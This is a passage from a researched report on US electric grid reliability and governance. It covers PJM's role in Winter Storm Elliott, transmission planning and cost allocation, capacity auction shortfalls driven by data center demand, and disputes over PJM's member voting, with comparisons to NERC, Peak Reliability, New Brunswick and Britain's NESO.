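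PJM also came close to shedding load. It called five times on an agreement with its northeastern neighbors that gave it access to up to 1,500 MW of reserves. It could still have lowered voltage across its system to save about 1,700 MW, but it later described a "very real risk" of having to cut off customers. The Midcontinent ISO got through December 23 partly by calling on 3,000 MW from small generators at customers' sites and from customers who had agreed to use less.

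### How one area's shortage became another's

The comparison is unfair because the organizations were trading power throughout the storm. On the afternoon of December 23, LG&E/KU was importing 400 MW from PJM to make up for problems at its own plants. At 4:29 p.m. PJM stopped the delivery because its own plants were failing and demand was rising. TVA then supplied 400 MW under a reserve-sharing agreement, until it too ran short. At 5:58 LG&E/KU began to disconnect customers. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) lists the loss of both supplies among the causes.

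PJM had also sent emergency power to TVA, but cut it back on December 23 because a line in PJM's territory was over its limit. FERC found that most canceled deliveries during the storm resulted instead from plant failures in the exporting area.

The rules allow an operator to cancel exports to protect its own customers, and PJM had helped its neighbors while it could. But the cancelled exports partly explain both why PJM avoided load shedding and why Kentucky did not. If PJM's plants had performed better, LG&E/KU might have kept its customers connected.

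Frequency across the whole interconnection also fell, reaching 59.936 hertz at 4:25 a.m. on December 24, slightly below the level at which operators are supposed to respond. The combined area control error of the areas in the most trouble was −2,754 MW. PJM accounted for −2,162 MW of this, partly because it had lost another 1,400 MW of generation in the previous five minutes. Frequency recovered as PJM and others took stronger emergency measures. These included cutting power to customers in some neighboring areas, which helped to stabilize the grid for PJM's customers too.

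### Ownership, size or location?

Southern Company's performance is the main reason to doubt that independent operators do better. It is a large integrated utility in the same region as the companies that shed load, and it met a record December demand without cutting off customers. Like PJM, it exported power at first and later needed help. Emergency imports from Florida Power & Light, another integrated utility, allowed it to send some power to South Carolina. The storm was milder in parts of its territory, so luck may have helped.

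Size is probably an advantage. A large area can usually find spare plants within its borders, while a small one may depend on imports that disappear when its neighbors run short. The four control areas in the Carolinas that shed load belonged to a group that shared reserves, but the agreement could do little once all of them were short. But size was not enough for TVA, which serves 10 million people.

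Climate also affected the results. Freezing caused 43 percent of the lost generation in the Southeast, compared with 27 percent in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Many plants in warm regions stand in the open to avoid overheating in summer, which leaves them more exposed to cold. An independent operator that took over the same southern plants would have faced the same problem.

The ranking was reversed in the Texas freeze of 2021, when three system operators shed load and the Texas operator accounted for most of the load shed. That week the Midcontinent ISO could draw power from the milder East, and Texas mostly couldn't. In 2022 the East was short of power too, so strong transmission links helped less. In both storms, the outcome depended heavily on who had power to spare and whether lines could deliver it.

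Past performance would have been a poor predictor of performance in either storm. The rolling blackouts of 2022 were the first in TVA's 90-year history, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *TVA makes upgrades to avoid future power outages following Winter Storm Elliot*. Utility Dive reports that NERC's assessment for that winter had rated the risk of load shedding at both TVA and Duke as no higher than low.

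The storm is therefore some evidence for pooling plants over a wide area, which is one of a system operator's main jobs. It doesn't show that the operator has to be independent of the plants' owners, because the old tight pools did the same job without that independence, and a large enough utility could too.

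## Can an operator plan investment that other firms must make?

In a storm, an operator can only share out power from plants and lines that companies built years earlier. It also has to plan for the years ahead, and it depends on other firms much more in planning than in dispatch. An operator may find that a region needs a $1 billion line by 2035, but it can't build the line, grant the permits or decide alone who will pay. NERC's standards can't require anyone to build it either.

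An integrated utility could choose between a new line and a new plant in a single decision, subject to its state's approval. In most regions with a system operator, three separate processes have replaced that decision.

| Process | What the operator does | Who has to act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Regional transmission plan | Finds future weak points in the grid and selects lines to fix them | Line companies, which build them, and states, which grant most of the permits |
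| Interconnection study | Works out which grid upgrades a proposed plant needs | The plant's developer, who decides whether to pay and go ahead |
| Resource adequacy requirement | Calculates how much generating capacity the region needs | Investors, whom the operator can't order to build |

### The regional transmission plan

Planners start with a forecast of demand and a list of the plants they expect to be running. They model the future grid and apply the N-1 criterion to it, much as dispatchers do with the present one. If losing one line in 2032 would overload another, the plan has to include a remedy. Planners also look for lines that would pay for themselves by bringing in cheaper power. The operator then assigns each project to a company, which applies for permits in every state the line crosses.

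Even assigning a project to a utility can lead to litigation. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington was considering whether FERC can make utilities sign agreements for certain projects that PJM assigns to them directly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Doubts FERC Overstepped On PJM Project Rules*.

Utilities plan many other projects themselves. In PJM, a utility that wants to replace an old line or strengthen its local network can propose a "supplemental" project. PJM checks that the project won't harm the rest of the grid but doesn't decide whether it's needed. The utility earns a regulated return on the investment whether or not the project is needed.

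FERC's Order 1000 of 2011 required utilities to take part in regional planning and to have a method for sharing the cost of regional lines among customers roughly in proportion to their benefits. It also removed from federal tariffs the local utility's first right to build those lines. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2014. But Order 1000 regulated the planning process and didn't require any region to approve a line.

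FERC's Order 1920, issued in May 2024, requires planners to look at least 20 years ahead, compare at least three scenarios and count seven specified kinds of benefit. The Federal Register (2025) describes the purpose as finding, evaluating and selecting better regional lines and sharing their costs fairly. Planners still don't have to select any particular line. In later revisions, FERC strengthened the states' role by requiring the utilities or their operator to file any cost-sharing method that the region's states agree on, even if the utilities or operator prefer another. Transmission owners objected that this infringed their right to propose rates. FERC largely rejected their arguments in April 2025, as RTO Insider's *FERC Issues Order 1920-B Upholding States’ Role in Cost Allocation* reports.

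Utilities and environmental groups have challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia. FERC filed its defense in January 2026, arguing that the order is within its authority and builds on Orders 888 and 1000. Bloomberg Law's *A Dozen Attorneys General Back FERC Transmission Planning Order* (2026) reports that 12 state attorneys general supported the order in February. The case still appeared undecided in early December, and the order remained in effect.

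### Who should pay for a shared line?

Suppose a $900 million line would be worth $800 million to one state, $400 million to a second and nothing to a third. If they split the cost equally, the third state would pay $300 million for no benefit. If they paid in proportion to their benefits, the first would pay $600 million and the second $300 million, and both would gain.

But the benefits are forecasts, and each state has reason to argue that its own are small. If the second state persuades the planners that the line is worth only $100 million to it, its share falls to $100 million. The first state's share rises to $800 million, which leaves it with no gain, so it may stop supporting a line that is still worth building.

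Courts have accepted rough estimates of who will benefit from new lines, but not guesses. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a plan to spread the cost of PJM's largest new lines across all its utilities, because FERC hadn't shown that the Midwestern utilities would benefit enough. In 2013 the same court accepted a similar plan for the Midwest ISO, where the evidence of shared benefits was better.

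### Seventeen lines in the Midwest

The 2013 case concerned 17 "multi-value projects" that the Midwest ISO had approved in December 2011, at an expected cost of about $5 billion. Most of the region's best wind sites lay far from its large cities, and several states had passed laws requiring utilities to buy renewable power. The governors of five states had already jointly identified areas for wind farms. FERC had approved a cost-sharing formula a year before the ISO approved the projects, so the states didn't have to negotiate a new one for each line.

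The ISO also evaluated the lines as a group. A single line might have helped mainly one state, but the 17 together offered some benefit to every part of the region, and customers across the region pay for them according to how much energy they use. Michigan objected that its law limited how far it could count wind power from other states, but this did not persuade the court.

Companies built all 17. The last one, between Iowa and Wisconsin, began carrying power in September 2024, almost 13 years after its approval and after long lawsuits over its route through a wildlife refuge. The ISO estimated in 2017 that the benefits would be 2.2 to 3.4 times the costs, but it was assessing its own plan, so the estimate deserves some caution.

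### Planning between regions

Planning across operators' borders has produced far less. Order 1000 required neighboring regions to coordinate but not to write a joint plan. A line between two regions can have its costs shared under the order only if both regions select it for their plans, and each region applies its own tests.

Suppose a $1 billion line would be worth $900 million to one region and $600 million to its neighbor. The neighbor's fair share of the cost, in proportion to its benefit, is $400 million. But half of its benefit comes from fewer shortages in severe storms, and its planning rules count only savings on fuel. Those rules put its benefit at $300 million, less than its share of the cost, so it rejects the line. The two regions lose a project whose total benefits exceed its cost by $500 million.

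The Midwest operator and SPP did several joint studies in the 2010s without agreeing on any lines. They later planned a group of lines near their border by a different method, which charges mainly the new power plants that will use them. The Midwest operator and PJM have agreed mostly on small upgrades. In August 2026 FERC approved a way to share the cost of certain Midwest operator projects located in PJM's territory, according to Dorsey's *August 2026 Energy Law Month in Review* (2026). But those projects came from the Midwest operator's own plan and are meant to benefit its region.

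If a state refuses or delays a permit for a transmission line, FERC may issue one itself, provided the line is in a national corridor designated by the Department of Energy. *DOE cancels 3 national transmission corridors, citing ‘Green New Scam’* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the department canceled three proposed corridors in August 2026. The department had earlier said that projects in those corridors would help PJM secure enough capacity and strengthen links between SPP and part of the West.

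### The interconnection study

A company that wants to connect a new plant must first ask the operator to study it. The operator's engineers add the plant to their model of the grid, repeat the N-1 tests and list the upgrades that would prevent overloads. Under the usual "but for" rule, which FERC's *Docket No. EL26-7-000* explains, the company pays for any upgrade that the grid wouldn't need without the plant.

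Withdrawals slow these studies because each one can change the results for the projects behind it. Suppose three 200 MW plants want to use a line with 450 MW to spare. If engineers study them in order, the first two fit and the third has to pay for a $60 million upgrade. If the first plant then withdraws, the third no longer needs the upgrade, but engineers have to repeat its study to confirm that. Developers couldn't know their costs without applying, so many submitted speculative projects and dropped the expensive ones.

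FERC responded in 2023 by requiring operators to study projects in groups and to demand larger deposits from developers and proof that they control their sites. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs FERC's Revised Grid Hookup Policy* reports that the appeals court in Washington upheld the policy in July 2026.

PJM had largely stopped processing new applications for several years while it cleared a backlog. The first group under its new process drew 811 applications. PJM (2026) reported that 617 projects, with nearly 169 GW of capacity, remained when the first phase of study began on September 28. PJM expects the process to take one to two years. It also opened a temporary fast track for large projects backed by a siting authority, and in October it accepted the first three, totaling just over 2,100 MW. In November PJM (2026) proposed to study new plants and large new customers together and finish within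 a year.

Slow studies can't be the only reason for the lack of new plants in PJM. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) stated in June that more than 55 GW of generation had already cleared PJM's queue, but that developers needed contracts with data centers and more transmission. Thomas heads a group of power producers, who would benefit from such contracts. Still, 55 GW is a lot of capacity, about a third of PJM's peak demand.

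### One day in ten years

Most American regions aim to have enough capacity that a shortage forces load shedding on no more than one day in ten years, on average. To find how much capacity that takes, analysts simulate many possible years with different weather and plant failures. They count the days on which supply would fall short and add simulated capacity until the average drops to 0.1 days a year.

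The standard limits only the average number of days with shortages. If such days occurred at random, a region that exactly met the standard would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one in any ten years. The standard also doesn't account for the size or length of a shortage. Cutting off 50 MW for an hour and cutting off 20,000 MW from morning to night each count as one day.

Planners usually express the result as a reserve margin, the percentage by which installed capacity must exceed the highest expected demand. With a forecast peak of 100 GW and a 15 percent margin, a region needs 115 GW. If the forecast should have been 105 GW, the region needs 120.75 GW, which is 5.75 GW more. If the forecast is instead 5 GW too high, the region buys 5.75 GW it doesn't need. That would cost about $540 million a year at the price in PJM's latest auction, about $257 a day for each megawatt of installed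 capacity.

Where integrated utilities remain, they generally build or buy capacity with their state's approval. PJM instead runs an auction in which owners commit to have plants available for a particular year, and the companies that supply customers pay for those commitments. The auction is normally held about three years ahead, to leave time for construction. But it fixes the payment for only one year, while a new plant may need decades of income to recover its cost.

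### PJM falls short

In December 2025 PJM's auction failed to secure enough capacity for the first time since the market began in 2007. The next auction, in July 2026, also failed. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) reports a shortfall of 6,831 MW, after reducing each plant's capacity to allow for likely failures. The reserve margin for the year from June 2028 is 14.7 percent, against a target of 20 percent.

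PJM says this means it will have thinner reserves and run more risk, but not necessarily that it will have to cut off customers. The same margin would have met its 2021–22 target of 14.7 percent, but PJM has since changed how it rates plants, so the two years are hard to compare directly.

Higher prices have brought little new supply. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $325 for 2028–29, yet new plants and improvements to existing ones added only 525 MW in the latest auction. Developers had little time to react, because PJM held that auction about 23 months before the year it covered. Earlier disputes over market rules had delayed PJM's auctions, and a statement in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000* describes PJM as in "a constant state of triage" ever since.

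The $325 price was also a ceiling, which PJM adopted under pressure from state politicians. PJM acknowledges that a ceiling can reduce investment. But without one, customers might have paid existing plants much more even though nobody could build new capacity in time.

Data centers account for most of the expected growth in demand. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected its summer peak to rise by about 70 GW, to 220 GW, over 15 years. PJM's *Planning* puts the growth from data centers at up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030.

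### The forecast PJM doesn't control

PJM has a queue for new plants but none for new customers. It relies on utilities to report the data centers they expect, and it has to judge which ones will be built. If a developer asks three utilities to serve a 500 MW site but means to build only one, the forecast can be 1,000 MW too high. With a 20 percent reserve margin, PJM would then seek 1,200 MW of unneeded capacity.

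In September 2026 PJM (2026) described new checks on its demand forecast. Utilities must report the status of their contracts and ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere. For the first few years of the forecast, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a contract for electric service. It also hired a consultant to independently assess data center demand.

PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the gap left by the July auction. Utilities soon lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies then estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A drop of that size corresponds to a reduction of only about 4 percent in forecast peak demand.

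*A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls for stronger checks on the forecasts that utilities submit. R Street also notes that utilities in restructured states had cited the auction shortfalls as their main argument for owning power plants again. Some of the firms that supplied the forecasts therefore stood to gain from high ones, though that doesn't show that they inflated them.

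### Who pays for the extra capacity?

In its special purchase, the "reliability backstop", PJM would offer plants contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, the full 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and 630 MW would cost about $130 million a year.

PJM's members had discussed a voluntary plan in which companies would sign up for the capacity they wanted. The board decided that this plan would not give enough assurance that the gap would be filled. PJM (2026) therefore proposed a compulsory purchase and a registry of large customers, which distribution companies must help compile.

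FERC accepted much of the backstop in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, largely over concerns about who would pay. In October PJM (2026) filed a new version that divides the cost among its zones according to how much their large customers are expected to grow. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027.

PJM can send the bill to the companies that supply customers, but states regulate most retail prices. PJM said the success of its backstop auction plan depended on states protecting other customers from costs that data centers cause (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The federal Department of Energy also wants large new users to pay for the plants and lines that serve them.

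PJM also proposed that when supply was short, it would cut power to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore has to plan for data centers without full control over when they can connect, how firmly it must serve them or what they pay.

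### Federal orders to keep old plants open

The Department of Energy has added capacity more directly, by using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which was written for emergencies, to stop old plants from closing. Constellation Energy had planned to shut two units at its Eddystone plant near Philadelphia in May 2025, but a series of the department's orders has kept them available. An August 2026 order, listed in the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), covered August 23 to November 20.

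These orders take effect much faster than a new plant or line can be built, but they bypass the auction meant to decide which capacity is worth paying for. They can also discourage investors, since a new plant may have to compete with old ones that the government keeps open. FERC must then decide who bears the cost. For plants belonging to two Indiana utilities, it allowed the costs to be shared across the northern and central parts of the Midwest ISO's region, Utility Dive reported in March 2026.

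### Local projects or state permits?

Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, blames the shortage of regional lines mainly on the utilities that own the existing grid. In *Is the Utility Transmission Syndicate Forever?* (2021), he argues that they have kept control of planning despite FERC's reforms. Order 1000 exposed regional lines to competition but left local projects largely exempt, so utilities had good reason to invest in local ones. A regional line might also bring in cheap power that competes with a utility's own plants.

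The Organization of PJM States (2026), which represents state regulators, makes a related argument in its court brief defending Order 1920. It blames unreasonable transmission rates in PJM on flawed planning and poorly matched cost sharing, and argues that PJM and the states must counter the line owners' monopoly power. Utilities reply that much of the grid is old and that they must replace local lines whether or not anyone builds regional ones.

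Others blame the states, which can refuse permits for lines that mainly help their neighbors. In 2016 PJM approved a line between Pennsylvania and Maryland to relieve congestion. Pennsylvania's commission refused it in 2021, partly because the line would have raised power prices in parts of the state while lowering them elsewhere. In 2025, nine years after PJM approved the line, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could not block it by rejecting PJM's finding that the region needed it.

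Permitting delays approved lines, but it can't explain why planners approve so few lines between regions, because a line must be in a plan before it reaches the permit stage. Peskoe's account better explains why so few are approved, though disputes between states over costs could also be the cause. In the Midwest, states and utilities had agreed on a common purpose and a way to pay, and all 17 lines got through the permit process.

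Neither explanation accounts well for PJM's capacity shortage. The shortage covered the whole region, so better lines inside PJM would have helped mainly by allowing more new plants to connect. Demand forecasts had risen faster than anyone could build plants, the auctions gave developers less than two years' notice, and many projects that had cleared the connection queue still had no buyer. An integrated utility would have faced the same uncertainty about data centers. But it could have started building with its state's approval, and its customers would have paid much of the cost if the data centers never came.

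## Who controls the operator, and can its members leave?

PJM's capacity shortage has drawn attention to how it makes its rules. PJM is a private company that FERC regulates as a public utility. It gets much of its authority from agreements with the companies it directs, so those companies help write its rules. Some of them can also leave, which gives them influence even when they lose a vote.

### The board, the members and the right to file

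PJM has 1,111 members, including utilities, power plant owners, large customers and traders, according to minutes it published in March (PJM, 2026). The nine voting members of its board cannot have financial ties to these companies, but the companies elect them to three-year terms and can remove them. In 2025 the companies removed two, including the chair, Mark Takahashi, as Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton (2026) report in *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction*. A board member can therefore lose the job by angering enough companies, despite FERC's independence rules.

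PJM can't change an important rule without going to FERC, and the Federal Power Act offers two routes. *A "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) explains how they differ. Under section 205, the filer only has to show that its proposal is "just and reasonable", and FERC must generally accept it even if the commissioners would prefer something else. Anyone can use section 206, but the filer must first prove that the existing rule is unjust and unreasonable. FERC then chooses the replacement, which may not be the one the filer wanted.

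Suppose the current rule is acceptable and a new one would be somewhat better. A company with section 205 rights can get the new rule by filing it. Nobody else can, because the current rule isn't bad enough to fail the test in section 206. The holders of section 205 rights therefore choose among reasonable rules, and at PJM several groups hold these rights.

| Subject | Who can file under section 205 |
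|---|---|
| The tariff, including the capacity market | PJM's board |
| The operating agreement, including energy market rules, regional planning, members' voting and board elections | PJM, but only if the members approve |
| Cost recovery for local transmission | The transmission owners |

Changing who decides a matter is difficult. Transmission owners proposed letting PJM make planning decisions without the members' approval, and FERC rejected the plan. A federal appeals court upheld the rejection in June (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal*).

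### How two sectors can block a change

*Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network* (Blumsack, 2026) describes how PJM's members vote. Each member belongs to one of five sectors: companies that own transmission lines, companies that own power plants, distributors, end-use customers, and "other suppliers", which includes the remaining members, such as traders. Each sector's score is the share of its votes in favor, from 0 to 1. A proposal passes if the five scores add up to more than 3.335, about two-thirds of the maximum.

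One sector can't block a proposal alone, because the other four can supply 4.0. Two sectors can block it if they vote solidly against it, because the other three can supply only 3.0. About 17 percent of the voters in each opposing sector would have to change sides for the proposal to pass.

The sectors differ greatly in size, and other suppliers make up about two-thirds of the voting members. Suppose there are 450 voters: 300 other suppliers, 60 generation owners, 45 distributors, 30 end-use customers and 15 transmission owners. If the distributors and end-use customers vote no and everyone else votes yes, the proposal fails with 375 votes in favor and 75 against. The generation and transmission owners, who also have 75 votes together, could block a proposal too. If only the 300 other suppliers opposed a proposal, it would pass with a third of the votes.

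In February 2019 a proposal to change how PJM prices reserves had broad support in a lower committee, but distributors and end-use customers defeated it in the full Members Committee. PJM's board then took its own version to FERC under section 206. FERC approved that version in May 2020 and reversed much of its decision in December 2021.

In a 2023 vote on the capacity market, none of the 20 competing proposals drafted by PJM and its members won enough support, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Members Committee (MC)*. But the board had section 205 rights over the capacity market, so it could file a plan anyway, and FERC accepted much of it within months.

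Technical questions are less contentious. For example, in February 2026 one of PJM's senior committees endorsed the reserve margin for the 2028–29 auction with a voting score of 4.281.

Other operators make it harder to block proposals. PJM requires two-thirds of the vote, whereas New York's ISO requires 58 percent for most proposals and New England's requires 60 percent for market rules. The Midcontinent ISO's members vote only to advise its board, and California's ISO holds no votes. Blumsack suggests lowering PJM's threshold to 3.0 out of 5 and notes that the 2019 proposal would then have passed.

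### Who wins the votes?

*Can capacity markets be designed by democracy?* (Yoo and Blumsack, 2018) and several later studies found that, on the most contentious issues, generation owners and transmission owners tend to vote together against a coalition of distributors and end-use customers. The owners have blocked reforms that might have lowered capacity costs, and the distributors and customers have blocked reforms that might have raised them. Blumsack concludes that neither side consistently wins in the Members Committee.

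Shelley Welton, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era* (2021) that operators now make decisions with large effects on the public while the private companies that dominate their membership protect their own position. Other researchers agree that PJM's voting system favors the established companies that designed it and makes it harder for new technologies to enter.

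Both findings can be true. A system in which either side can block change protects the existing rules, which established companies helped write. Members also never vote on some important questions. For example, transmission owners keep the right to file for the cost of local projects, and a study of members' votes would miss that influence.

Companies can also gain influence before the final vote. In PJM's lower committees, each affiliate of a member has its own vote. A utility group with one voting member and three affiliates therefore has four votes when a lower committee chooses which proposal to send up, but only one in the Members Committee. Blumsack can't measure the effect well because PJM publishes little detail about votes in the lower committees.

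Over a thirteen-year period, about 60 percent of the members entitled to vote in PJM's Members Committee never did. Following PJM's debates takes staff time and technical knowledge, which a large utility can supply more easily than a small company can.

Blumsack attributes some of the conflict to PJM taking on more jobs. PJM's governance suited a technical organization that ran the grid and gave everyone access to it, but PJM now also runs a capacity market that moves billions of dollars between companies and customers. He suggests letting states buy capacity themselves, while PJM keeps technical tasks such as calculating how much capacity the region needs.

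### Does self-regulation still suit the industry?

A similar question arises about NERC, because the companies that must follow its standards also vote on them. Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that self-regulation can work when companies have technical knowledge the government lacks, have reason to police one another, and want roughly what the public wants.

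Regulated monopolies came fairly close to meeting these conditions. A utility could recover the cost of safer equipment from its customers, plus a profit. It had reason to watch its neighbors, since their failures could black out its own territory. When the power failed, regulators knew which utility to blame.

Competition weakened these incentives. If one plant owner spends $5 million on heaters and its rivals don't, it can't simply raise its price to recover the money. After a shortage, generators, line owners, the system operator and regulators can all blame one another. Macey and colleagues add that much of NERC's expertise comes from utilities with large conventional plants, and that its standards favor those plants over newer technologies such as batteries. They want the government to oversee reliability more directly.

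They accept that responsibility may never have been as clear as the industry claimed when it lobbied for self-regulation. The western blackouts of 1996 support that doubt, since trees disconnected lines that belonged to integrated utilities.

First and Faugust (2025) defend the present system in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. They work in FERC's legal office, which helps oversee NERC, though the views are their own. They describe the system as combining the industry's technical expertise with "significant federal oversight", and emphasize how much it has changed over twenty years. FERC and NERC have extended the rules to new kinds of power plants, added standards for extreme weather and moved to risk-based enforcement.

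The history of reliability rules also complicates the claim that self-regulation is left over from the monopoly era. Binding self-regulation was partly a response to competition, although the industry largely wrote the terms. NERC's forerunner relied on peer pressure. In 1997 and 1998, its own panel and a government task force both concluded that the rules had to be binding, and the task force linked this need to growing competition. NERC's board approved a draft law in February 1999, with support from a broad group of industry organizations. Congress passed it almost word for word after the 2003 blackout.

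Both sides accept that companies' expertise matters, so they mainly disagree about whether FERC's review makes up for the companies' conflicts of interest. The long delays before standards on freeze protection and solar plants took effect support the critics. But a government agency might not have been faster, since FERC itself took 15 months to approve the cybersecurity standard that NERC submitted in December 2024.

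### Peak Reliability loses its members

Companies can't opt out of NERC's standards, but some can change the body that directs them. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not require PJM's utilities to get its permission before withdrawing, though FERC still reviews the rates that apply afterward. FirstEnergy moved its Ohio lines from the Midwest ISO to PJM in 2011. LG&E/KU, which cut off customers in the 2022 storm, had left the Midwest ISO in 2006. Blumsack notes that the threat of withdrawal can make it hard for PJM to adopt important but controversial rules.

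In the West, departures put an entire coordinator, Peak Reliability, out of business. After the 2011 blackout, WECC separated its reliability coordination from its enforcement work. In 2014 Peak, a new independent company, took over as coordinator for nearly all of the Western Interconnection except Alberta. It maintained a shared model of the western grid, which addressed one of the main weaknesses investigators had found.

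In late 2017 Peak began exploring a plan with a PJM subsidiary to run electricity markets in the West that would have competed with California's ISO. In January 2018 California's ISO announced that it would leave Peak, become its own coordinator and offer the service to other utilities at a lower price. SPP made a similar offer. In July, with many of its members preparing to leave, Peak decided to close. It stopped operating in December 2019.

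When some companies leave a coordinator, the others have more reason to follow, because the coordinator needs about the same control rooms, software and staff whether it serves seven companies or ten. If it costs $40 million a year and ten members share the bill equally, each pays $4 million. After three leave, the other seven pay about $5.7 million each. California's ISO and SPP could charge less partly because they already had control rooms for their own grids.

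Most western utilities chose California's ISO as their coordinator, others chose SPP, and British Columbia's utility became its own. The utilities saved money, but the West gained new borders between coordinators, like the one that caused trouble in Ohio in 2003. The region had no cascading blackout as large as the one in 2011 in the first few years after the change, but such blackouts are too rare for that to show much about the new arrangement.

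Peak's members could choose another coordinator, but NERC's rules required them to have one, and the new coordinators had to pass a certification review before taking over.

### New Brunswick takes its operator back

In 2004 New Brunswick, a Canadian province with fewer than a million people, divided its government-owned utility, NB Power, into separate companies and created an independent system operator. The government hoped to attract competing generators, but few came. NB Power's companies still produced and bought most of the province's electricity, so the operator mainly coordinated parts of one public utility.

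In 2011 the provincial government proposed putting NB Power back together, arguing that this would reduce duplicated administration. A law did so in October 2013 and moved the system operator's work into the utility. NB Power kept a published transmission tariff open to other companies, which also helps it trade with the United States.

Independence protects a utility's competitors, so it mattered less in New Brunswick, which had few of them. The province's operator also had to spread its costs over a small grid. But the decision affected people outside the province, because the operator was also the reliability coordinator for Nova Scotia, Prince Edward Island and part of northern Maine. An integrated utility now does that job. By contrast, Nova Scotia passed a law in 2024 creating its own independent operator.

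### The governors and PJM

States have no formal authority over PJM's decisions. By contrast, the states in SPP and the Midcontinent ISO have a role in filing some rules with FERC, and New England's states have a committee with defined duties. As electricity prices rose, governors in PJM's region turned to complaints, letters and threats.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with FERC and then negotiated the capacity price ceiling with PJM. In mid-2025 nine governors demanded two of PJM's nine board seats for the states' nominees, according to Inside Climate News. The board rejected their candidates, including Mark Christie, a former FERC chair, as E&E News' *Governors push PJM to hold down power costs* reports.

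In September 2025 Governor Shapiro said that Pennsylvania would leave PJM if it didn't change (Malik, Saul and Kendall, 2025, *Pennsylvania threatens to go 'own way' if grid won't change*). But states aren't members of PJM, so the utilities that own the lines would have to withdraw (WHYY, *Pennsylvania leaving regional electricity grid is still on the table, Shapiro says*). Those lines would still connect to the rest of PJM's grid, and power would still flow across the border, so a new operator would have to coordinate with PJM continuously.

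American Electric Power (AEP), a large utility that joined PJM in 2004, made a more direct threat in May 2026, when it said it was considering leaving both PJM and SPP. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, complained about how long it took to connect new power plants and data centers, according to Utility Dive and Bloomberg's *US Utility Threatens to Quit Power Grids on Data Center Rift* (2026). WVTF's *AEP teases possibility of leaving regional grid organization* (2026) raised the possibility that this was a negotiating tactic, and a company with lines in several of PJM's states can get attention without leaving.

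The threats helped to extend the price ceiling, but changing who makes the rules has proved harder. In January 2026 governors and the White House agreed to seek an extension, and PJM accepted one.

At a conference on July 23, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, gave PJM's members and other interested groups until the end of September to agree on reforms. PJM's chief executive, David Mills, asked for the right to file changes to the operating agreement under section 205 and for board terms of six to nine years. Peter Lake, a White House energy official who had chaired Texas's utility commission, blamed ERCOT's problems in the 2021 freeze on a similar governance structure. He argued that operators should give companies "a voice but not a veto". The freeze only weakly supports his argument, because a more independent board would still have had no authority over the gas wells.

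In August PJM published a plan with eight reforms. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026) describes them as intended to strengthen PJM's independence and define the states' role more clearly. Consumer advocates and a group of members each wrote a rival plan. On September 30 the Members Committee voted on all three and approved only the plan from the group of members.

PJM's plan would have let states file proposals on resource adequacy directly with FERC. The members' plan removed that right, according to the advocacy newsletter Power Play NJ (2026) in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator*. State officials objected that the members had given themselves new filing rights and control over the states' voice on resource adequacy. FERC had asked for a more independent board, but the process still let the companies that would lose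 influence decide first. Those companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some influence, since they put their plants and lines under PJM's rules and a change can cost them a great deal.

FERC's power to impose its own plan is uncertain. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not replace the board of California's ISO. The R Street Institute argues that precedent limits FERC's ability to dictate many specific reforms. Peskoe (2026) replies in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* that FERC can change the division of filing rights and the committee that nominates board members.

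All 13 governors in PJM's region and the mayor of Washington, D.C., launched a joint group in October to give the states a stronger voice, according to Newsroom America's *Governor Sherrill Joins Bipartisan PJM Governors' Collaborative to Tackle Energy Costs* (2026). As of November 2, neither Pennsylvania nor AEP had left PJM, and FERC had not acted on the members' plan. Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) urged FERC to reject the plan.

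### Britain's state-owned operator

Britain's system operator has no members, so it faces no member votes or threats to leave. The government bought the operating business from National Grid for £630 million and opened it as the National Energy System Operator (NESO) on October 1, 2024. NESO balances the grid across England, Scotland and Wales, while National Grid and two other companies still own the high-voltage lines.

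The main reason was a conflict of interest. National Grid earned a return on new lines, while its operating business advised on whether Britain needed them. The two businesses had been legally separate companies since 2019 but still had the same parent. In 2021 the energy regulator, Ofgem, recommended full independence and estimated that it could save consumers between £400 million and £4.8 billion by 2050, a range too wide to give much idea of the likely benefit.

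NESO has a broader planning role than an American operator. The Energy Act 2023 made it responsible for planning across electricity and gas and let it require companies to provide information. It is also preparing a national plan for where new power plants and storage should go. But private companies still build most of them, and ministers and Ofgem make many of the final decisions. Ofgem licenses NESO and regulates its spending, which grid users pay for through charges.

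An early case showed the value of separating the operator from the owner of the lines. In March 2025 a fire at a National Grid substation cut off power to Heathrow Airport and closed it for most of a day. The government and Ofgem asked NESO to investigate. NESO reported in July that tests in 2018 had detected moisture in the equipment that later failed, and that National Grid had not dealt with the problem. A year earlier, the operator was still a National Grid subsidiary and would have been investigating its own parent company.

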